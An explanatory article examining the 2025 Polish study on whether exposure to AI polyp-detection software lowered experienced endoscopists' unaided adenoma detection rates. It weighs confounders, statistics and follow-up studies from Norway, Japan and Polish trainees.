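# Did AI assistance weaken doctors' own polyp detection? The 2025 Polish colonoscopy study and the debate over deskilling

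## What the Polish study measured and found

Deskilling is a decline in a person's ability to do a task without a tool, caused by having worked with the tool. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a much-discussed possible case among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. Before the clinics introduced software that points out suspicious growths in the bowel, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the patients they examined. In the months afterwards, on days when the software was off, they found such growths in 22.4%.

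Three questions are easy to confuse here: whether detection fell, whether working with the software caused the fall, and whether the fall reflects a lasting loss of skill. The published figures are mostly evidence about the first, and understanding them requires some background on what the doctors were doing and how their profession measures it.

### Colonoscopy and the adenoma detection rate

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera at its tip through the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while watching the lining on a monitor. The endoscopist looks for polyps, which are growths on the lining, and especially for adenomas, which are benign but can turn into cancer. Adenomas can usually be removed through the same tube, so a colonoscopy can prevent cancer as well as find it.

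There is some debate about how much it prevents. The largest test is NordICC, a trial that assigned 95,000 people in Norway, Poland, Sweden and the Netherlands to either a single screening colonoscopy or no screening. Oslo University Hospital reported in *European trial led by Michael Bretthauer fast-tracked in The Lancet* (2026) that after 13 years, 1.46% of the screening group had developed colorectal cancer, compared with 1.80% of the other group. The disease had killed 0.41% of the screening group and 0.47% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

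All of this depends on the doctor finding the adenoma, so doctors are measured by their adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer Screening, Diagnosis and Treatment*, individual doctors' rates range from 7% to 53%, and Corley and colleagues found that each extra percentage point was associated with a 3% lower risk of colorectal cancer. In Dutch data on more than 420,000 colonoscopies, which GI & Hepatology News covered in *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate* (2026), patients whose doctors fell outside the top group for ADR had roughly two to three times the risk of a cancer appearing more than four years later.

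The link between a doctor's adenoma detection rate (ADR) and patients' later cancer risk may not hold at higher ADRs. Pilonis, Spychalski and colleagues (2025), in *Adenoma Detection Rates by Physicians and Subsequent Colorectal Cancer Risk*, followed 485,615 patients of 789 doctors in the Polish screening programme, where the median ADR was 21.8%. Among doctors who started below 26%, patients of those who improved had 31.8 later cancers per 100,000 person-years, against 40.7 for patients of those who did not. Above 26%, improvement made no visible difference (23.4 against 22.5). The two rates in the deskilling study, 28.4% and 22.4%, lie on either side of that level. But Pilonis and colleagues studied screening patients and individual doctors, so their results don't translate directly into a number of extra cancers.

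Another limit of ADR is that it depends on the patients as well as the doctor, which matters a good deal for a before-and-after comparison. In the deskilling study, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, and in 30.2% of men and 22.6% of women. If a clinic starts seeing younger patients, its ADR will drop even if its doctors work exactly as before.

### What the software adds

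Polyp-detection AI, also called computer-aided detection (CADe), is software that marks suspected polyps on the live colonoscopy image. The Polish centres used ENDO-AID, a system from the Japanese equipment maker Olympus. It uses a neural network that Olympus trained to detect suspected polyps in real time (Olympus, 2020). When it detects one, it draws a green outline around it on the main monitor, according to *The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method of Improving the Diagnosis of Neoplasms by Colonoscopy*, a report on a 400-patient trial of the system. The doctor still steers the camera, judges whether the outlined patch is a real polyp and decides what to remove.

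Doctors miss growths either because they fail to recognise one on the screen or because they never bring that part of the lining into view, as Xu (2026) explains in *Comparative Efficacy of Different AI Systems for Polyp Detection by Size*. The software helps doctors recognise growths on the screen, but it cannot outline one hidden behind a fold.

In trials, the software helps doctors find more polyps, but mostly small ones. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection* (Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues, 2024) pooled 44 randomised trials covering 36,201 procedures and found an adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it. (The counts given for the higher figure, 7,098 of 16,253, work out to 43.7%, so one of these numbers is probably wrong.) Doctors found about as many advanced growths, meaning cancers and the adenomas closest to becoming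 cancer, with the software (0.16 per colonoscopy) as without it (0.15). The share of patients with at least one advanced growth rose slightly, from 11.5% to 12.7%. Doctors using the software also removed almost two extra harmless polyps in every ten procedures. Xu's pooling of 13 trials likewise found nearly all the gain in polyps of 5 mm or less, though results varied widely between trials and one affiliation listed on the paper is a company that makes such a system.

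Results vary from place to place. Spada and colleagues measured an adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 50.2% with ENDO-AID and 40.5% without it in an Italian trial included in the review *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy: A Systematic Review of Adenoma Versus Polyp Detection Rates*. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a German trial of a different system, found no added benefit among highly experienced doctors. As of September 2026, no randomised trial had shown that such software leads to fewer cancers or deaths, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy, Endoscopy, and Digital Pathology*.

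The ACCEPT trial (Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention) was set up to test whether using AI in colonoscopy helps prevent cancer. It is to enrol about 220,000 people attending bowel cancer screening in Europe and Japan and follow them for cancer and death as well as adenomas, according to the University of Oslo's *Quality of cancer screening programmes*. The trial began in Poland at the end of 2021 with a pilot of just over 1,000 participants, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention* on CORDIS, the European Commission's research portal. The deskilling study is a by-product of that pilot.

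### How the comparison worked

In the ACCEPT trial, the date of a screening colonoscopy determines whether the patient is in the group with AI or the group without it. The AI processor comes on automatically on some days and stays off on others.

The centres also examined many people outside the screening programme, for reasons such as symptoms or follow-up of earlier polyps. The date determined whether the software was on for all patients, so these diagnostic patients also had colonoscopies with it on some days and without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues studied the diagnostic patients, not the trial's screening participants. Summaries can suggest otherwise. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, describes the study's patients as taking part in ACCEPT.

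The four centres introduced ENDO-AID on 25 November, 26 November, 7 December and 14 December 2021. The researchers included colonoscopies from roughly the three months before and after each centre's date, all between 8 September 2021 and 9 March 2022. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the system. They also excluded patients whose medication or clotting disorders ruled out removing tissue, pregnant women, people with inflammatory bowel disease or earlier bowel surgery, and anyone referred for a known growth. They counted only procedures by doctors who had worked in both periods.

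That left 2,177 colonoscopies in three groups:

- 795 before the introduction, all unaided;
- 648 after it, unaided because they fell on days when the software was off;
- 734 after it with the software on.

The main comparison is between the 795 earlier colonoscopies and the 648 later ones, all done without AI by the same doctors. If all else stayed equal, the only difference was that the doctors had used the AI software in other procedures by the time of the later group. Their exposure was modest. The 734 AI-assisted procedures average 39 per doctor, not counting any the doctors did with the software among the excluded procedures and the screening patients.

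These were not beginners. All 19 (16 physicians and three surgeons) had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their experience averaged 27.6 years.

The word "randomised" appears in most accounts of the study, but it applies only to the months after AI was introduced. Switching AI on or off by date could at best make the two groups from those months comparable with each other. It did not match patients from the autumn with patients from the winter, so the headline result rests on an ordinary before-and-after comparison. Zhou points out that even for the later months, the paper does not make clear whether every unaided patient was randomly assigned to that group.

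The study counted a colonoscopy as a success if the doctor found at least one adenoma or a cancer. It left out sessile serrated lesions, a flatter kind of growth that can also become cancerous, to match the older studies that linked ADR to later cancer.

### The size of the fall

Before AI was introduced, doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 unaided colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 unaided colonoscopies (22.4%). The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, or about a fifth of its starting level. *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* (The ASCO Post, 2025) describes this as a 20% relative and a 6% absolute reduction.

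With a few hundred patients on each side, some difference would appear by luck alone. The standard way to allow for this is a 95% confidence interval. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two rates and n₁ and n₂ for the two numbers of patients. The typical size of the luck in the difference, its standard error, is then

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Detection rates of 0.284 in 795 colonoscopies and 0.224 in 648 give a standard error of 0.0229, or 2.29 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the observed difference gives the interval that Budzyń and colleagues report, a fall of between 1.6 and 10.5 points. If researchers repeated such a study many times and calculated an interval this way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. The reported interval excludes zero. The corresponding p-value is 0.0089, which means that if the true rates were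 equal, a difference at least this large would occur less than 1% of the time.

So random variation in which patients were examined is a poor explanation for the fall. But the confidence interval accounts only for that variation, and it would be the same if the rate fell because the winter's patients had fewer adenomas to find.

The study addressed part of that worry with regression, which estimates the change while holding other recorded differences constant. The odds of detection are the number of colonoscopies with a detection divided by the number without one. They were 226 to 569, or 0.397, before AI was introduced and 145 to 503, or 0.288, afterwards. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 0.73, and a ratio below 1 means detection became less likely. Accounting for some doctors finding more than others regardless of the period changes the ratio to 0.70. Also adjusting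 for the patient's sex, age above or below 60, and alarm symptoms such as bleeding or weight loss brings it to 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.89.

Applied to the starting odds, the adjusted odds ratio of 0.69 corresponds to an ADR of roughly 21.5%, close to the 22.4% observed, so the adjustment changed very little. The ratio does not mean that doctors found adenomas in 31% fewer patients. Sex and age at that cut-off do not explain the fall, but factors that were unrecorded or left out of the model might. One obvious candidate is Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists.

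With the software on, doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3%. That is 3.0 percentage points higher than their rate without it in the same months, but the formula above gives an interval from 1.5 points lower to 7.5 points higher. The 25.3% is lower than the 28.4% they had reached in the autumn with no software, although chance could explain this drop (odds ratio 0.80, interval 0.63 to 1.02).

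From these three rates, the Polish researchers suggested that randomised trials may overstate the software's benefit. If exposure to AI makes doctors worse when they work without it, the unaided arm of a trial no longer represents ordinary colonoscopy, and some of the software's apparent benefit comes from the doctors' worse performance in that arm. Zhou finds this hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether the doctors in the unaided arms had used the software before. The researchers repeated the suggestion in December 2025, but described their study as meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle them. They were replying to several letters, including one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) that has the same title as the study.

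### Adenoma counts, advanced adenomas and cancers

ADR treats a patient with one adenoma the same as a patient with six, so the study also measured the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy. This fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, which was similar to the fall in ADR. The p-value was 0.071, above the usual threshold of 0.05, but this isn't evidence that the number held steady. A few patients have many adenomas, which makes the average noisier than ADR and the same proportional fall harder to distinguish from chance.

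Among patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, the average number found was 1.91 before AI was introduced and 1.92 after. The decline therefore came entirely from a larger share of patients in whom doctors found no adenomas. Doctors may have overlooked lone adenomas, or fewer of the patients may have had any.

The number of advanced adenomas, which are closer to cancer in size or structure, was 0.062 per colonoscopy before AI was introduced and 0.063 after. This is the most reassuring result in the paper, and it would fit with trials showing that the software mostly affects detection of small growths. But the estimate is imprecise because the two groups together had only about 90 advanced adenomas. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.03 to 0.03. A change of 0.03 would be nearly half the starting figure, so the data cannot rule out a large drop or a large rise.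 Doctors found six cancers in the first period and eight in the second.

### Differences between centres and doctors

The fall varied widely between centres. Budzyń and colleagues give each centre's count before AI was introduced and its total for both periods, so the count afterwards is the difference between the two. The intervals for Centres 2 and 4, and the upper end of the interval for Centre 3, are calculated with the same formula as above. The paper gives that upper end as 2.8, evidently missing a minus sign.

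| Centre | ADR before | ADR after, unaided | Change in points (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 (−17.4 to 0.6) |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 (−10.3 to 8.7) |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 (−21.4 to −2.8) |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 (−11.9 to 4.2) |

Detection fell at all four centres, but only at Centre 3 does the interval exclude zero. If each centre had kept its earlier rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 45 more of the later patients, about 23 of them at Centre 3. At the other three centres combined, the rate fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, a drop of 4.5 percentage points with an interval from −9.5 to 0.6. The evidence that the overall fall was more than chance therefore depends heavily on Centre 3, which had by far the highest rate in the earlier period and still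 had the highest in the later one.

Most of the individual doctors also found adenomas less often afterwards, and only four improved. Many did too few procedures for their individual rates to be reliable, as the paper acknowledges. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to the same 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. Nothing in the study's design explains why AI exposure should affect women so much more. The paper leaves this question to further research, but with only five women in the group, one or two of them may account for much of the difference.

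## Whether AI exposure caused the fall

The Polish researchers initially thought AI exposure caused the fall. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior", because it appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors. The main alternative explanation is that the doctors' skill did not decline and something else changed that winter, most likely the patients.

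### The researchers' case

Detection fell at all four centres. If each centre's rate had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all four falling would have been one in sixteen. Budzyń and colleagues also grouped the examinations by the reason for doing them and found a lower rate in all five groups, although each group was too small for its fall to be statistically significant.

Some changes in the patient mix should have raised detection. The share of men, who have more adenomas, rose from 38.0% to 45.4%. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 7.6 percentage points higher in men than in women, so this shift alone should have raised the overall ADR by about 0.6 points. The researchers make the same argument about sedation, which rose from 77.1% to 81.9% of patients. This argument is weak because the ADR in their own data was about the same in sedated patients (25.9%) as in other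 patients (25.1%).

Age worked in the other direction, as the median age fell from 62 to 59. But ADR was 20.8 points higher in patients aged 60 and over than in younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 points to produce the whole fall in ADR. The three-year drop in the median suggests a much smaller shift, and the regression also adjusted for this age split.

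The researchers also argue that doctors with decades of experience would not get worse on their own within a few months. They suggest that people who get used to a decision aid become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. In GI & Hepatology News, Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist at Temple University who was not involved in the study, compared this to drivers paying less attention in cars with self-driving features.

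### Experiments on attention

The researchers cite two eye-tracking experiments to support this mechanism. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (Troya, Fitting and colleagues, 2022), 13 physicians and eight nurses watched 29 short colonoscopy videos. Seventeen showed one polyp each. The other 12 showed none, but in each the software mistakenly outlined some normal lining. Every participant watched all the videos twice, three weeks apart, once with the software's outlines and once without, and pressed a button when they saw a polyp.

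The participants' eyes moved less with the outlines on, travelling a median of 232.7 cm compared with 248.9 cm without them, a reduction of 6.5%. In the videos without polyps, where participants had to keep searching, the reduction was 11%. Troya and colleagues suspected that people were waiting for an outline to appear. But the participants found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps with or without the outlines, and about equally fast. The clearest harm was that they mistook normal lining for a polyp more often with the outlines on, in a median of six videos instead of four.

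The other experiment concerned breast screening. In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) asked 52 people to search 100 synthetic images for clusters of tiny calcium specks, which can be a sign of breast cancer. The participants searched alone in one condition, and in the other they searched first and then saw the computer's prompts. When they knew prompts were coming, they looked at less of the image beforehand. With the prompts, they found more of the targets that the computer marked, but the number of unmarked targets they found did not change significantly.

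Budzyń and colleagues wrongly say this experiment showed that physicians' detection fell significantly when they expected AI support. The participants were not experts, and the fall was in how much of the image they looked at.

Both experiments found that people search less when they have help or expect it, but neither found that they missed more. Neither tested how people search when they know they will have no help, which was the Polish doctors' situation in the main comparison. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University of London, connected the Polish result with automation bias, which means deferring to a machine when it is wrong, including when it fails to flag something. But the software was off, so the doctors had no output to defer to. For AI exposure to explain the fall, the habit of searching less would have to carry over from days with the software to days without it.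 That is possible, but neither experiment provides evidence for it.

### What else changed that winter

Tucker was commenting in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. In the same piece, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, gave several reasons to doubt that AI exposure caused the fall. The most concrete is that busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas. The study includes 795 colonoscopies from before AI was introduced and 1,382 from after, counting those done with and without the software. Osmani also noted that new technology often brings new routines, which the study did not measure.

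The workload argument is weaker than it looks from these totals. Both include only diagnostic patients, and the researchers attribute the increase mainly to the suspension of screening in January. If diagnostic patients from the waiting lists took the screening patients' places, the doctors may have been no busier than before. The published figures don't include the total number of colonoscopies each doctor did, so it is hard to tell whether their workload rose.

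A change in the patients seems more likely to me than tired doctors, and the researchers themselves list the suspension as a potential confounder.

Patients who had waited months may have had less urgent complaints or fewer risk factors than those the centres saw in the autumn.

Polyp detection rates vary a good deal with the reason for the colonoscopy. In the Norwegian study *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), doctors found a polyp of 5 mm or more in about 56% of patients who came for follow-up of earlier polyps or cancer, but in only about 30% of those with symptoms. The Polish records give no reason for 37% of patients overall, and this share rose from 35.1% to 39.8%. The main regression does little to correct for this, because it separates only patients with alarm symptoms from everyone else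 and so groups follow-up patients with those whose reason is unknown.

Even so, with a gap like the Norwegian one, the share of patients examined for follow-up would have to fall by about 22 percentage points, with patients examined for symptoms taking their place, to lower detection by six points. The recorded share of follow-up patients rose slightly, from 15.0% to 17.1%. A change in the reasons for colonoscopy is therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall, though it could explain part of it, as could differences in family history, smoking or age within the two broad age groups.

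Zhou considers differences between the earlier and later patients a major concern, and notes that the paper does not describe in detail how the researchers selected them. The centre counts add to this concern, because the four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 colonoscopies before AI was introduced. Such similar counts would be unlikely if each centre had included every eligible patient over about three months. The paper mentions no target of 200 per centre, and the similarity may be a coincidence. But if there was such a target, the total of 795 does not show how many patients the centres saw in the autumn, and the apparent near-doubling of procedures is partly an artefact.

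The study also has no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the lining while pulling the tube out. Doctors generally find more adenomas when they withdraw more slowly, and Zhou points out that a change in withdrawal time could have affected ADR considerably. Faster withdrawal would suggest that doctors were looking less carefully and had not lost the ability to recognise a polyp. It would not by itself settle whether AI was the cause, since doctors might hurry because of a fuller schedule or because they had come to rely on the software.

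A comparison group could have dealt with many of these problems. Researchers could have measured the change in ADR at similar clinics that did not adopt AI that winter and subtracted it from the change at the four centres. But all four centres introduced the software within 19 days of each other, shortly before the screening programme stopped. Anything else that lowered detection at Polish colonoscopy clinics around the turn of the year would therefore look like an effect of AI. It would also tend to lower detection at all four centres, so the consistency across centres that impressed the researchers does not favour AI exposure over such a cause. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, also lists time trends, changes in the mix of patients and seasonal variation as possible explanations.

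### Detection with the software on

Even on days with the software on, ADR was 25.3%, below the autumn's 28.4%. Across all the later colonoscopies, with and without the software, it was 24.0% (331 of 1,382), which was 4.5 points below the autumn rate (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 8.3 points).

This combined figure helps with one possible selection problem. If staff had steered certain patients towards days with the software on, that could have lowered the rate on the other days, but not the rate for all patients combined.

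The combined figure also makes the simplest version of deskilling less plausible. In a trial that Budzyń and colleagues cite, the same software raised ADR by about a fifth. If the doctors and patients had not changed, ADR with the software on should have been roughly 34%. If instead the doctors were as good as before but the winter's patients had fewer adenomas, 22.4% would be what a careful doctor finds without the software. Adding a fifth gives about 27%, which is close to the observed 25.3%. A change in the patients would therefore explain both later rates.

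AI exposure could also explain both, but only if doctors became less careful on all days and the software made up for only part of this. That is possible because the software cannot help when a doctor doesn't look behind a fold. The researchers also suspect that trials exaggerate the software's benefit, which would make 25.3% less surprising.

The difference in detection rates between days with and without the software is too uncertain to decide between these views. Its confidence interval includes both no benefit and a gain of 4.5 percentage points, which would be a one-fifth improvement. Even a precise estimate could not show a loss of unaided skill, because both sets of days came after the doctors had started using AI.

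### The doctors and centres behind the fall

The five female doctors' detection rate fell much further than the 14 men's. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more of the later patients, 26 of them examined by the women. (The same calculation by centre gives 45, because the centres' shares of the procedures changed too.) So the five women account for about two thirds of the fall, although they did only 27% of the later unaided colonoscopies.

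The women's fall was 12.2 points larger than the men's, with an interval of 1.8 to 22.6, calculated as before. Chance variation in the patients they saw therefore does not explain the difference very well. But the researchers looked at many subgroups, which tends to turn up some striking differences. The women may also have worked at different centres from the men. Centre 3 had both the highest starting rate and the largest fall, and if several of the women worked there, the larger falls among women and at Centre 3 may be largely the same pattern. The published figures do not show which doctors worked where.

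Regression to the mean may explain some of this pattern. A centre's measured rate depends partly on how often its doctors usually find adenomas and partly on luck. The centre with the highest rate in one period has probably had good luck, so its next rate will tend to be lower even if nothing changes. Centre 3's starting rate of 39.7% was based on 199 patients and had a standard error of about 3.5 points, so luck could easily account for several points of its 12.1-point fall.

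Budzyń and colleagues mention this possibility. They also suggest that centres with lower starting rates had less room to get worse, and Romańczyk and Budzyń told GI & Hepatology News that the result shows even highly skilled doctors can be affected. Regression to the mean explains the differences between centres better than it explains the overall fall, because it should have raised rates at the centres that started low, but those rates fell slightly.

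### How much 19 doctors can show

Bhuta doubted that so few procedures could support real conclusions, since his own ADR might vary by 8% or more by chance. He is right about individual doctors. The Polish doctors averaged 42 unaided colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 34 after, and with so few, the change in one doctor's rate has a standard error of about 10 points. Pooling all 19 doctors averages out most of this chance variation, so the overall confidence interval is much narrower.

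But pooling patients doesn't make up for having few doctors. The researchers' regression lets each doctor start from a different detection rate, but assumes that AI exposure changes every doctor's odds of finding an adenoma by the same factor. If the effect varies between doctors, the estimated average effect also depends on which 19 doctors were in the study, and the model leaves out that uncertainty.

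A rough calculation shows how much it could matter. Write s for the standard error from the luck in which patients the doctors saw, which is 2.29 points, and τ for the standard deviation of the doctors' true responses. The standard error of the average response is then about

√( s² + τ²/19 )

If τ is 5 points, the interval for the fall widens from 1.6–10.5 points to about 1.0–11.1. If τ is 9 points, the interval reaches zero. These figures assume that all the doctors did the same number of procedures. They didn't, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. The individual rates are too noisy to show what τ is, though the difference between the women and the men suggests that it isn't zero. The conclusion that detection fell among these 19 doctors still holds, but it is less certain that other doctors would show a similar fall, even if AI was the cause.

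### Whether three months is long enough

Osmani also questioned whether a doctor with over 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. In a report by Michigan Public (2025), an outside commentator thought three months was very short, and Romańczyk said the team had been "quite surprised" by the result.

The researchers cite the same short period in support of their explanation, because experienced doctors' skills should not change much in so little time. Both arguments depend on such skills being stable. If they are, a lasting loss of the ability to recognise polyps is the least likely explanation. The more likely ones are a change in how carefully the doctors looked or a change in the patients and working conditions. Osmani allowed for the first of these, suggesting that doctors might have changed their habits in a way that affected their work without AI. Pedersen and colleagues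 point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software in other procedures at the time, so any effect might disappear once they stopped.

By December 2025, in their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues had become more cautious. They still cited research on pilots whose manual flying skills had declined with heavy use of automation, but wrote that the field needs high-quality clinical studies to determine "whether this effect is genuine". They asked for careful attention in such trials to control conditions and changes over time, the two main weaknesses of their own comparison. The original paper proposes randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work through periods with and without AI exposure in a random order. An event such as the suspension of screening would then affect doctors in both conditions at once.

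## What studies in other countries found

Researchers in Norway and Japan, and a second team in Poland, have measured unaided detection in doctors who had used polyp-detection AI. None of them found the decline that would be expected if using AI weakened doctors' own detection. But each study differs from the original Polish study in ways that could hide a decline, and the largest study of the software in everyday use, from the United States, did not measure unaided detection.

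### Norwegian doctors before, during and after AI

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian outpatient clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Together they did 5,013. Before the study, six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The AI system was GI Genius, which Medtronic sells.

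The outcome was PDR-5, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway's national quality registry uses it instead of ADR because the doctor can record it without waiting for a laboratory to examine the tissue.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal | Odds ratio, after against before (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 304 of 1,075 (28.3%) | 291 of 1,088 (26.7%) | 284 of 1,045 (27.2%) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
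| Inexperienced (7) | 216 of 678 (31.9%) | 257 of 651 (39.5%) | 173 of 476 (36.3%) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Among the experienced doctors, unaided detection fell by 1.1 percentage points. The formula used earlier for the Polish rates gives an interval from a fall of 4.9 points to a rise of 2.7. A change in the mix of patients may explain part of this small fall. The share who came for follow-up of earlier polyps or cancer dropped from 11.4% to 8.0%, while the share with symptoms rose. Doctors find polyps much more often in follow-up patients, so that shift alone would lower PDR-5 by about 0.8 points. From the start to the end, the rate rose for three of the six doctors and fell for the other three.

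The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the software on, but the odds ratio of 1.03, which allows for differences between doctors, suggests they kept almost none of the gain after the software was withdrawn. The raw figures suggest a larger lasting gain because the three doctors with the lowest starting rates did only 56 colonoscopies between them in the last phase, which pushed up the group's average. If every doctor had stayed at their starting rate, the average would have been 35.8%, almost the same as the 36.3% observed.

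The Norwegian odds ratios do not adjust for patients' age, sex or symptoms. The matching Polish figure is 0.70 (0.55 to 0.90), close to the adjusted 0.69. The experienced Norwegians' interval excludes both, so a fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely in their case. But the Norwegian and Polish intervals overlap, and the difference between the two results could itself be chance. Odds ratios are easiest to compare as logarithms, with standard errors that can be worked out from the intervals:

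z = (ln 0.93 − ln 0.70) / √(0.099² + 0.126²) ≈ 1.8

If AI exposure had the same effect in both countries, a gap at least this large would still occur about 8% of the time.

The two studies also measured different things. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy held steady in Poland, so the doctors there may mostly have been missing small growths. The Norwegian study used PDR-5, which leaves out polyps under 5 mm, so its figures would not show a drop in detection limited to those polyps.

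The timing also differed. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software by the final measurement, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, which is why Pedersen and colleagues think any deskilling may be temporary. (One of them, Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo, also worked on the Polish study.) The experienced Norwegian doctors' colonoscopies in the last phase came on average about four months after their AI-assisted ones. If doctors become attentive again within a few weeks of losing the software, their detection would look normal for most of that phase. The Norwegian study could have tested this idea by including some days without AI during the AI phase, but it had none.

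Another possible reason the experienced Norwegians lost nothing is that they never relied on the software. It did not raise their detection rate, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may be less enthusiastic about such a tool and use it less effectively. The inexperienced doctors did benefit from it, and their detection rate did not end up below its starting level either. But they were still learning, and their last-phase colonoscopies came on average 17 months after their first-phase ones, so improvement from practice could have hidden a loss from AI exposure.

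### Three years at a Japanese centre

A Japanese study comes closer to the Polish one in timing, because its doctors worked both with and without AI throughout. Unaided detection did not decline over the three years from January 2021 to December 2023. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a single centre that installed the software in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. They matched patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it, which left 2,356 in each group.

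The researchers tracked doctors' performance with cumulative summation analysis, which keeps a running score of a doctor's results against a target. Suppose the target is an ADR of 25%. In a simple version, the score rises by 0.75 after each colonoscopy in which the doctor finds an adenoma and falls by 0.25 after each one in which they don't. Over time, the score stays level for a doctor who finds adenomas in a quarter of patients and climbs for a better one. If a doctor's performance declines, the line bends downward. Doctors whose ADR had been at least 25% before the software arrived did increasingly well in their unaided colonoscopies, while those who had started below 25% showed no significant change.

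This is evidence against a steady erosion of skill over years of use, but weaker evidence against the drop within about three months that the Polish researchers reported. A drop in the first weeks could be hard to see in a three-year trend, especially if doctors were also improving for other reasons. Pedersen and colleagues similarly point out that doctors may get better or worse over such a long period regardless of AI.

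An editorial on the Japanese study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that it comes from one centre and that the team included developers of the software. The editorial also contrasts the result with a fall in detection in Poland, which it wrongly says followed the withdrawal of AI and was worst among less experienced doctors. The Polish doctors were still using AI, and all of them had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

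Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors in the Japanese data had found more large adenomas and more cancers in the rooms without AI. The figure for invasive cancers was 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it (p = 0.001). Henry and East suggested that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths and cause them to overlook dangerous ones. This harm would come from using the software rather than from a loss of unaided skill, but it would matter more to patients than a few missed small adenomas.

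In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues answered that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. The cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, and they argued that the software was unlikely to help detect growths of that size. They thought the two groups of patients more likely differed in some way the matching had missed. The share of patients with any advanced growth was similar, at 4.7% without AI and 4.1% with it.

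The percentages in this exchange are also misleading. With 2,356 patients in each group, 31 cancers would be 1.3%, not 1.8%. The published figures fit much better if they are shares of all the growths doctors found, which would be about 1,700 without AI and 2,300 to 2,400 with it. Finding many extra small growths lowers the share that are dangerous, even if doctors miss nothing. Per patient, the difference in high-grade adenomas almost disappears (79 against 72). Doctors still found about twice as many cancers without AI, but the p-value rises to about 0.03.

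That leaves much weaker evidence that the software distracts doctors. The explanation in the reply is reasonable, but it also weakens the study, because if the matching missed a difference large enough to double the number of cancers, the groups may have differed in other ways that affect detection.

Okumura and colleagues also caution that studies of deskilling vary too much in length, doctors and methods to allow definite conclusions. They mention the Polish study, a 2025 retrospective study by Takasu and colleagues, and a study of Polish trainees.

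### Trainees who learned with AI

The trainee study had the most favourable result. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors at one centre who had recently finished training, which required at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. Three had trained with ENDO-AID, the same system as in the deskilling study, and three without AI. The researchers examined each doctor's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training.

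The doctors who had trained with AI had an ADR of 35.5%, compared with 30.3% for the others, a difference of 5.3 points after rounding (2.9 to 7.6). They also found serrated lesions in more patients (12.5% compared with 7.1%). They seem to have taken about a minute longer to withdraw the tube, although withdrawal times were missing for 38% of patients. Orzeszko and colleagues think the software's frequent false alarms may have helped, because trainees who check each one get used to examining the lining closely.

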